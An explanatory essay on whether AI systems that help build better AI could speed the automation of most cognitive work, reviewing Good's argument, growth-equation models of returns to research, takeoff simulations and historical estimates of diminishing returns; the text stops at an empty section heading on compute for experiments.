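# Could self-improving AI bring forward the automation of most cognitive work?

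## What the question asks

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers and futurists. It now describes ordinary work in the AI industry. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If this feedback greatly speeds up AI progress, machines could take on most cognitive work well before past trends would suggest. That would matter to anyone about to spend eight or ten years training for a profession. Some of the disagreement about the answer arises because people use several words in the question to mean different things.

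### Cognitive work, AI research and compute

Cognitive work is work whose product is information, a judgement or a decision, such as a tax return, a diagnosis or a piece of software. Most jobs mix it with physical work, so economists usually count tasks instead of jobs. The standard American source is O\*NET, a database that covers the tasks and skills of about 1,000 occupations, as Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains. "Most cognitive work" can mean more than half of such tasks, weighted by the hours people now spend on them. Weighting by pay instead would give more influence to a few highly paid specialists, and could make the date of automation later if those specialists' tasks are automated last.

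AI research means the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, from ideas and code to experiments and training. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, divides this work between the two main technical jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a finer list of over sixty tasks, each scored from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). Separating the tasks is useful because AI systems could run experiments almost unaided while people still chose which ones to run, and the pace of research would then depend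 heavily on those people. Epoch AI also acknowledges that future systems might improve AI in ways that are not on any list of current human tasks.

AI companies use compute, or computing power, to train new systems, run finished ones and test research ideas. They can make progress by buying more compute or by finding ways to need less. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Debates about self-improvement focus mostly on this kind of software progress because, as Chan and colleagues explain, a company can use an improved AI system for further research almost at once, whereas better chips require years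 of manufacturing and construction.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Everyone who uses the term means some feedback from what AI systems can do to how fast they improve, but usage otherwise varies. A note from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, sorts the recent cases. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses it for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and says that no such system exists yet. According to Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Clark has elsewhere allowed a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies merely see their productivity compound, alongside this "maximalist"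 one.

"Recursive self-improvement" also has an older, narrower meaning. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, points out that when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the idea in 2008, he meant a single AI rewriting the program it was running on. That is different from a company using one model to help train the next. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that researchers use the same vocabulary for very different goals, from systems that revise their own answers to systems that conduct AI research.

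The widest sense is the most useful here because it leaves open how strong the feedback is, which is what we want to find out. Stronger conditions need separate names. Full automation of AI research means that AI systems can do every part of the research at least as well and as cheaply as people. Cunningham and colleagues call nearly the same condition "automatability" and add that it does not imply actual automation, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed in the work. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute.

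Neither condition implies the other. AI systems might do all of AI research, yet progress could still slow down because each improvement is so much harder than the last. Progress might also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers if their AI tools improve fast enough. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham's group uses the phrase more strictly, for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is a property of certain equations. The looser definition is the relevant one for a question about when work might be automated.

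There are also stages short of full automation. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose definitions Cunningham quotes, proposes three that apply to any sector. A sector reaches adequacy when it could produce something without humans, even if with great difficulty. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise productivity. A headline that AI "can now do AI research" might refer to any of these stages, which could be years apart.

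### Good's argument and its missing step

The classic case for an explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, a contemporary of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. His argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
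2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Vinge (1993) quotes both the forecast and the condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

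The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the first three. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take a very long time to do it, and still meet the definition of ultraintelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument with numbered premises and found that it rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He saw three ways this could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after, and so on.

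Every machine in that last series designs a better one, as Good's third step requires, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. Chalmers also discusses a series that Yudkowsky described in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of designers' working time, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physics would stop such a process before speed became infinite, but possibly not before it had gone far beyond human ability. Both series are compatible with Good's first three steps, so we can't infer from those steps which to expect.

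Thorstad (2024) goes further in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the explosion Good imagined requires rapid growth to last while intelligence rises by orders of magnitude, and that rapid growth often does not last. For example, a well-known 1960 model fitted past world population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. That seems right for the full singularity hypothesis, which holds that machines will end up as far above humans as humans are above mice. It has less force against the more modest possibility considered here. If feedback compressed ten years of progress into three and then faded, Thorstad's thesis would still hold, but many careers would be disrupted. Cunningham and colleagues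 take such temporary "growth spurts" seriously, but agree that Good was wrong to say an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, because progress in their models accelerates by itself only if the combined feedback passes a threshold.

Good's argument also differs from the present situation in its starting point. His machine already surpasses people at everything, so he had no need to ask whether its ability to design machines would carry over to law or medicine. Today's AI systems are entering AI research while they remain weaker than people at much else. Chalmers allowed for this in a more general version of his argument, in which one capacity, such as programming, amplifies itself and other capacities rise only to the extent that they are correlated with it. He says that whether they are correlated is a substantive question for each capacity. The economists in Cunningham's group similarly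 distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not.

### The capability date and the deployment date

The capability date is when AI systems could do most cognitive work if people used them for it. The deployment date is when they actually do most of it. A breakthrough in AI research affects the capability date directly, but it affects the deployment date only through employers, customers, courts and regulators, and most of what they do takes as long as it did before.

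Anthropic, which expects AI to become much more capable soon, says that recursive improvement alone would not immediately change how industry, society or markets work. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot learn what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace. Chan and colleagues also grant that superhuman AI might not accelerate technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory compliance take time. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss a further delay. Products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before their makers can fix them, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

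The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their outlook on this gap. *AI as Normal Technology* holds that benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, and that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself. Results on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, offer some support. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Slow deployment would explain this, but so would a benchmark that leaves out much of what the jobs involve, in which case the capability date had not arrived either.

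Some arithmetic shows how much the distinction matters. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. A speed-up is the current pace of AI progress divided by an earlier pace, so that a speed-up of 2 fits two years of earlier progress into one. Say that ten years remain, at the old pace, until machines perform most cognitive work. If all ten depend on AI research, a speed-up of 2 makes it five. Now say that four of the ten are years of deployment that AI research cannot hasten. Only the other six shrink:

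| Speed-up | Years to capability date | Years to deployment date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (old pace) | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 |

A speed-up of 2 saves three years compared with the old pace. Raising it to 10 saves another 2.4 years, and further acceleration can save at most the remaining 0.6. The saving also depends on when the speed-up begins. If a speed-up of 10 begins only after three years at the old pace, the total is 3 + 0.3 + 4 = 7.3 years, slightly longer than with an immediate speed-up of 2.

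The fixed four-year wait is the weakest part of the example. Deployment can begin before the capability date, so the two periods may overlap. More reliable systems would shorten the wait because they need less testing and supervision, and AI could also shorten it by doing some of the work of fitting AI into a firm. Politics could lengthen the wait. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects stopped by local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and faster change might well provoke more of it.

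### The chain of claims

To get from AI systems that help with AI research to a world that needs much less human skill, and sooner than expected, one has to accept five claims:

1. AI systems can do AI research, including the parts that call for judgement. Controlled tests and records from inside AI companies bear on this.
2. The feedback outruns diminishing returns. Good assumed this step. Growth models show what it requires, and historical data give some idea of whether the requirement holds.
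3. The gains spread from AI research to other fields, which is a matter of comparing AI's progress across kinds of work.
4. Employers adopt the resulting systems, which surveys of firms and labour-market data can track.
5. Demand for human skill then falls, along with the return on the years people spend acquiring it. This belongs to the economics of skill and schooling.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each claim had a four-in-five chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. Each claim can also be true to different degrees, which a single probability doesn't capture, and evidence may not settle the claims quickly. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or a much earlier plateau. They warn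 that new data may not resolve the dispute, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

If the feedback doesn't outpace diminishing returns, we lose the reason to expect a self-sustaining acceleration. Machines may still come to do most cognitive work, since AI was improving quickly before it contributed much to its own development. The claim about demand for skill can fail even if the other four hold. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once AI systems made code abundant. A skill that becomes a bottleneck can gain value, at least until machines can supply it as well.

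## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Whether AI research would speed itself up depends on two opposing effects. Better AI systems supply more research labour, which brings the next improvement sooner. But each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. I. J. Good considered only the first effect. Growth models include both, and most adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies.

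### The growth equation

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of compute can do. Let L be research labour, the amount of research going on at one time. The equation is:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises. Most authors also multiply the right-hand side by a constant, which only sets the unit of time.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

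The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. At β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. Steady growth therefore needs a growing research workforce, which is how Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies.

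Full automation changes where the workforce comes from. AI systems now do the research, so the amount of research labour depends on how much compute there is and how efficiently the software uses it. If compute is constant, L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = A^λ · A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growth rate of A rises as the software improves. If r equals 1, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If r is below 1, A keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

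The same ratio also applies when humans do the research. Steady growth requires L^λ to rise exactly as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. Past data on researchers and results can therefore be used to estimate r before AI research is automated. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, used this kind of evidence to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. A companion piece, Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explains why a feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee acceleration. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of research inputs has to take less time than the one before, even though it adds twice as much.

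Here r means λ/β, but Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2. Both measures exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, so either shows whether progress accelerates, but putting a value of one into a formula that uses the other gives the wrong speed.

People still do part of AI research, so the present loop is weaker than the fully automated one. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much weaker, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain since coding agents arrived at about 9%, and think it has been increasing.

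### How much the exponents matter

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it. The exponents are illustrative.

| λ | β | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 11.2 months | 84 months |

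Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. That takes just under three years in the top row and seven years in the bottom row, although the exponents differ by only 0.1 or 0.2. Twenty doublings would take about 43 months in the top row, 10 years in the middle row and 21 years in the bottom row.

The exponents matter much less when there are fewer doublings to go. Five doublings take 23 months in the top row, 30 in the middle and 35 at the bottom. If AI systems that had just automated AI research were only a few doublings away from doing most other cognitive work, it would hardly matter to someone choosing a career whether r was above or below 1, but it would matter a great deal if they were twenty doublings away. The equation doesn't show how many doublings remain, because A measures efficiency at AI research, and how that relates to competence in other fields, such as law, is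 a separate empirical question.

The equation also doesn't give the length of the first doubling. Full automation could shorten it by adding a very large number of AI researchers at once, so a forecast has to estimate that initial jump as well as the progress that follows.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The most detailed public model comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It assumes that from then on the company's compute stays constant and nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality.

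Davidson and Houlden change the standard equation in two ways. First, they make research depend on compute for experiments as well as on labour. They give labour an exponent α (alpha), with a middle value of 0.5, so acceleration requires α·λ to exceed β. In the top row of the table, λ is 0.6, so α·λ is 0.3, which is below β, and the ten doublings take 84 months instead of 35. With their own middle value for β, 0.25, r (now α·λ/β) is 1.2, so research still accelerates.

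The second change adds a ceiling, because software can't improve forever. Each doubling lowers r by a fixed amount until r reaches zero at the ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, they compared the roughly 10^24 operations a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning with an assumed 10^28 for training the first fully automated researcher. They then added guesses about how far learning could improve on the brain, for example through better teaching material. Together these gave 6 to 16 factors of ten of possible improvement. Since the effective compute used to train AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, they treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

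They ran the simulation many times, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (α·λ) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in a single year, and in 18%, more than ten years did. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to about 60% and 20%. They count progress from both software and compute, and attribute half of recent progress to each. With compute constant, all the progress has to come from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

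The initial speed-up matters most for the one-year results. To fit six years of software progress into one, software has to improve at six times its recent pace on average. Davidson and Houlden assume that an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32, so about 60% of runs start above 6. Fitting ten years of overall progress into one year requires an average speed-up of 20, and about 17% of runs start above that. The one-year results are therefore very close to what they would be if progress jumped at the moment of automation and then stayed at a constant pace.

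The effect of feedback is clearer over shorter periods. Fitting three years of progress into four months requires an average speed-up of 18. Only about 21% of runs start that fast, but 41% fit three years of progress into four months, so progress must have accelerated after the start in many runs. With the middle values, however, the acceleration ends only a sixth of the way to the ceiling, when r falls below 1.

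Davidson and Houlden themselves raise the objection that their precise percentages rest on guessed inputs. Under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", they say that they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Part of the evidence for the initial speed-up is a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20. The starting value of r was first estimated at 1.4, based on computer vision. Adjustments for better capabilities and later refinements raised it to about 4, and further adjustments, including one for the loss of growth in compute, lowered it to 1.2. Each step has a reason, but someone equally well informed could have arrived at a value well above or below 1.

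The results also depend on where the simulation starts. AI systems will probably speed up research before they can do all of it, so they will already have found some of the easier improvements by the time they can. In a version with a gradual build-up over five years, the chance of three years' progress in one hardly changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32%. Davidson and Houlden think this is because that version uses a higher r and a more distant ceiling. The three-year result is more robust, but every version assumes a jump of between twofold and 32-fold.

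Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if r stayed at its estimated historical level instead of falling, and if there were no other bottlenecks. In their calculation, the pace of progress rose tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

If r stays above 1, the standard equation implies that A becomes infinite in a finite time, which is impossible. In the top row of the first table, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The times add up to at most 46 months, however many doublings there are, so A would reach infinity within four years. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The usual view is that the equation might describe events well for a while and then stop applying.

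Ord's contribution was to ask what a real process would need in order to follow such a curve even approximately. In the equation, every tiny improvement contributes to further research at once. An actual AI company has to design a system, train it and put it to work before the system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and derives two results from it:

1. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the improvements are. Only a limited number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.
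2. If the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, there can be an asymptote even when each round adds very little. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year, so infinitely many fit into it. Rounds of a half, a third and a quarter of a year do not shrink fast enough, because their sum grows without limit.

Chalmers discussed a series of ever-faster computers in which doublings take two years, then one, then six months. This series satisfies the second condition because faster machines shorten each round. Ord traces the example to a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

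Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every round takes six months and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half, and could keep falling towards zero. Progress would be faster than exponential, but A would have no vertical asymptote, because each round would still take six months.

Training is the most obvious limit on generation time. Chan and colleagues note that a training run for a leading model can currently take three months or more, while the tenth doubling in the fast case above takes only 1.7 months. If each round produces one doubling and takes at least three months, the ten doublings take 38 months instead of 35. That delay is small, but the doublings then stop getting faster and take three months each.

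Companies can get round the limit by improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or by using more efficient software to shorten the training run. Davidson and Houlden tested the second option by using part of each software gain to speed up training, and their results barely changed. Ord still thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the program that organises its work, but that alone would soon stop yielding gains. Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

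Ord therefore expects an explosion, if one comes, to go through several phases. Progress would start out exponential at human speed, then accelerate as AI took over the work and shortened the rounds. It would then become exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a separate model. In that model, the length of the development cycle limits acceleration once research is moving fast, and the growing difficulty of research can later end it. If improvements spread between organisations, the whole industry's progress can also amplify itself even when no single company's does.

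Even without an asymptote, self-improving AI could bring forward the date when machines can do most cognitive work. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year. Ord's result also makes early signs harder to interpret, because monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% might look like the approach to an asymptote, but the same pattern could continue forever without reaching one.

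### Too many researchers at once

The standard equation also assumes that λ is constant, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. At λ = 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 4,000 times as fast. With enough researchers, the equation allows any improvement to be made in an arbitrarily short time.

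The economist Phil Trammell thinks this is implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a factory whose owners want to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, perhaps over several rounds. A good simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

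Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers themselves or the technology that lets them work side by side. He thinks that researchers have usually been the scarcer of the two. Automation could reverse this by multiplying the number of researchers far faster than anyone learns to organise them. There are then three possibilities:

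- The technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour. The standard model still holds, and r decides the outcome.
- It improves more slowly than that, but faster than AI software itself. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may make progress faster, but the acceleration doesn't last.

An estimate of r above 1 is therefore no longer enough to predict an explosion, but an estimate below 1 is still evidence against it, at least while compute and other inputs stay constant.

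AI research has two features that limit parallel work. Many computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra compute lets researchers run more experiments at once but doesn't make any one finish sooner. Researchers also have to pursue different plans and learn from each other's results, which becomes harder as their numbers grow. AI systems have an advantage here because a new copy can start with everything the others know, while a new human colleague takes months to train. Trammell accepts that this could bring a large one-off gain, and that AI researchers might also become more intelligent, which doesn't depend on their numbers. At present, though, copies of the same model tend to share blind spots. In Trammell's example, one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

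Trammell's argument shows that something is missing from the standard model, but not how much difference it makes. Hardly anyone has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which additional agents only duplicate work. He would then test whether better coordination tools move that point.

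A related objection is that L is a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always stand in for one outstanding one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, on that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper replaces L with two quantities: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Running more copies of a system gets more work done but doesn't extend the range of tasks it can do.

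This problem could bias the standard model in either direction. If progress depends on a few insights that today's systems can't produce, running a million copies of them won't help, and the model overestimates the effect of adding more. Ord argues that the model could also underestimate progress, because defining A as efficiency means the equation describes only an explosion in the amount of labour, while real AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. In that respect, the model gives something like a lower limit.

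### Chips and money

All of these calculations hold compute constant to isolate the effect of software, but the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022. When compute, C, also grows, research labour becomes C·A, and the growth rate of software becomes C^λ · A^(λ−β).

This changes the slow case in the first table, with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5. Better software still can't fully offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, but additional compute can make up the difference. If compute grows steadily, software eventually does too, doubling four times each time compute doubles. When r is below 1, progress therefore slows down only if compute stops growing or grows too slowly.

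AI might also increase the supply of compute, by designing better chips or by raising economic output, which would pay for more of them. Cunningham and colleagues combine such loops by asking, for each step in a loop, what percentage change in the output follows from a 1% change in the input. They multiply these figures along each loop to get its strength, then add up all the loops. Progress accelerates only if the total exceeds 1. In the slow case, existing software contributes 0.5 (1−β) and the research labour of AI systems contributes 0.4, for a total of 0.9. Compute could make up the difference. If each doubling of software efficiency led to more than a quarter of a doubling of compute, progress would accelerate even though r is only 0.8.

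In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a model of the whole economy. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output finances more research. They say in their summary for general readers, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, that three quantities determine whether growth becomes explosive: the share of income that goes to workers, how steeply returns diminish in fields such as algorithms and chips, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector.

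With values drawn from past data, automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold for explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services, because returns have diminished much less steeply in chip research than in other fields. In one simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors produced a mathematical singularity within six years.

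Davidson and colleagues give most of the reasons to read these figures with care. The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both leave out bottlenecks, because they use a standard formula in which more of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If some necessary tasks still require humans, each additional AI worker contributes less, and growth gradually slows. The economists expect such bottlenecks to matter. They show that AI could still overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough, but the answer then depends on the future pace of automation, which the model would ideally help to predict.

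Passing the threshold also doesn't mean that explosive growth will come soon. In the simple software model, λ = 0.51 and β = 0.5 are just enough for acceleration. If the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling is only 0.7% shorter than the one before, and the curve takes 72 years to reach its asymptote. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that an economy just over their threshold might take many decades to explode.

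The two additional loops are also slower than the software loop. Making better chips requires factories, which take time to build, and the economic loop depends on the same employers, customers and regulators whose decisions delay the deployment date beyond the capability date. Investors can pay for chips ahead of revenue, and have done so on a vast scale, but the loop can continue only if customers eventually pay for the work.

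## Past data on diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In growth models, the outcome of automating AI research depends on r, the returns to research effort. Nobody can yet measure r for fully automated research. The available estimates come from a period when people did the research and compute grew several-fold a year. We need to know how reliable those estimates are, and whether r would stay the same if the number of researchers multiplied while compute did not.

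### Estimating r from past progress

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. Both growth rates are hard to measure.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort. For software efficiency they had only an average growth rate, so they assumed steady progress. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible intervals were wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. If the model is right, each interval has a 90% probability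 of containing the true value. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Paper counts miss ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models use residual connections, for instance, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while language-model algorithms became three times as efficient each year. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, r is just below 1. This estimate leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that choices about what to include matter most in young fields, where a narrow count of researchers starts from a small base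 and can grow much faster than a broad one.

Software efficiency is no easier to measure, because researchers usually infer it from whatever improvement the growth of compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that it triples each year for pretraining alone, and another, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that it grows tenfold each year for all of model development. If research effort triples each year, the first gives an r of 1 and the second an r of 2.1. The estimates of r for AI also concern the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model after training. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research has similar returns for both.

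Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, assuming Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are correct. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace, and nine doublings take 17 months in total.

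A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, however. It means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill accept that their data can't separate the two exponents, and hope that the ratio is still about right. But the timing also depends on the difference between the exponents. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the pace would take about three years to rise tenfold.

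### Research in other industries

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling sharply. By the time of the study, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, not that r is below 1, so it is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it sounds. Chip density doubled about every two years, or some 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, r was far lower. Erdil and colleagues report that productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, which gives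 an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives 0.32. These measures of effort include spending on equipment as well as people, so extra researchers alone would have achieved less.

Past values of r therefore fall both above and below 1, and it isn't clear which industry AI research resembles. Young fields may also behave differently from old ones. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, the productivity of cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then declined.

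Economists also dispute how much the historical figures prove. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's productivity growth by the number of researchers that year, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity for many years afterward. The OECD considers the choice of metric central to the dispute, since research productivity counts as falling only if one expects constant effort to bring constant percentage gains. Erdil and colleagues found that American research effort and productivity rose so steadily together that 66 years of data contain about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations. They could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity.

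The problem is at least as serious in AI, where staff, compute and data have all grown quickly at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The forum post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* gives rough figures for annual growth: three- to fourfold for algorithmic efficiency, 1.6-fold for effective research labour and fourfold for hardware. If hardware caused most of the efficiency gain, adding AI researchers without adding hardware would achieve little.

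### Compute for experiments

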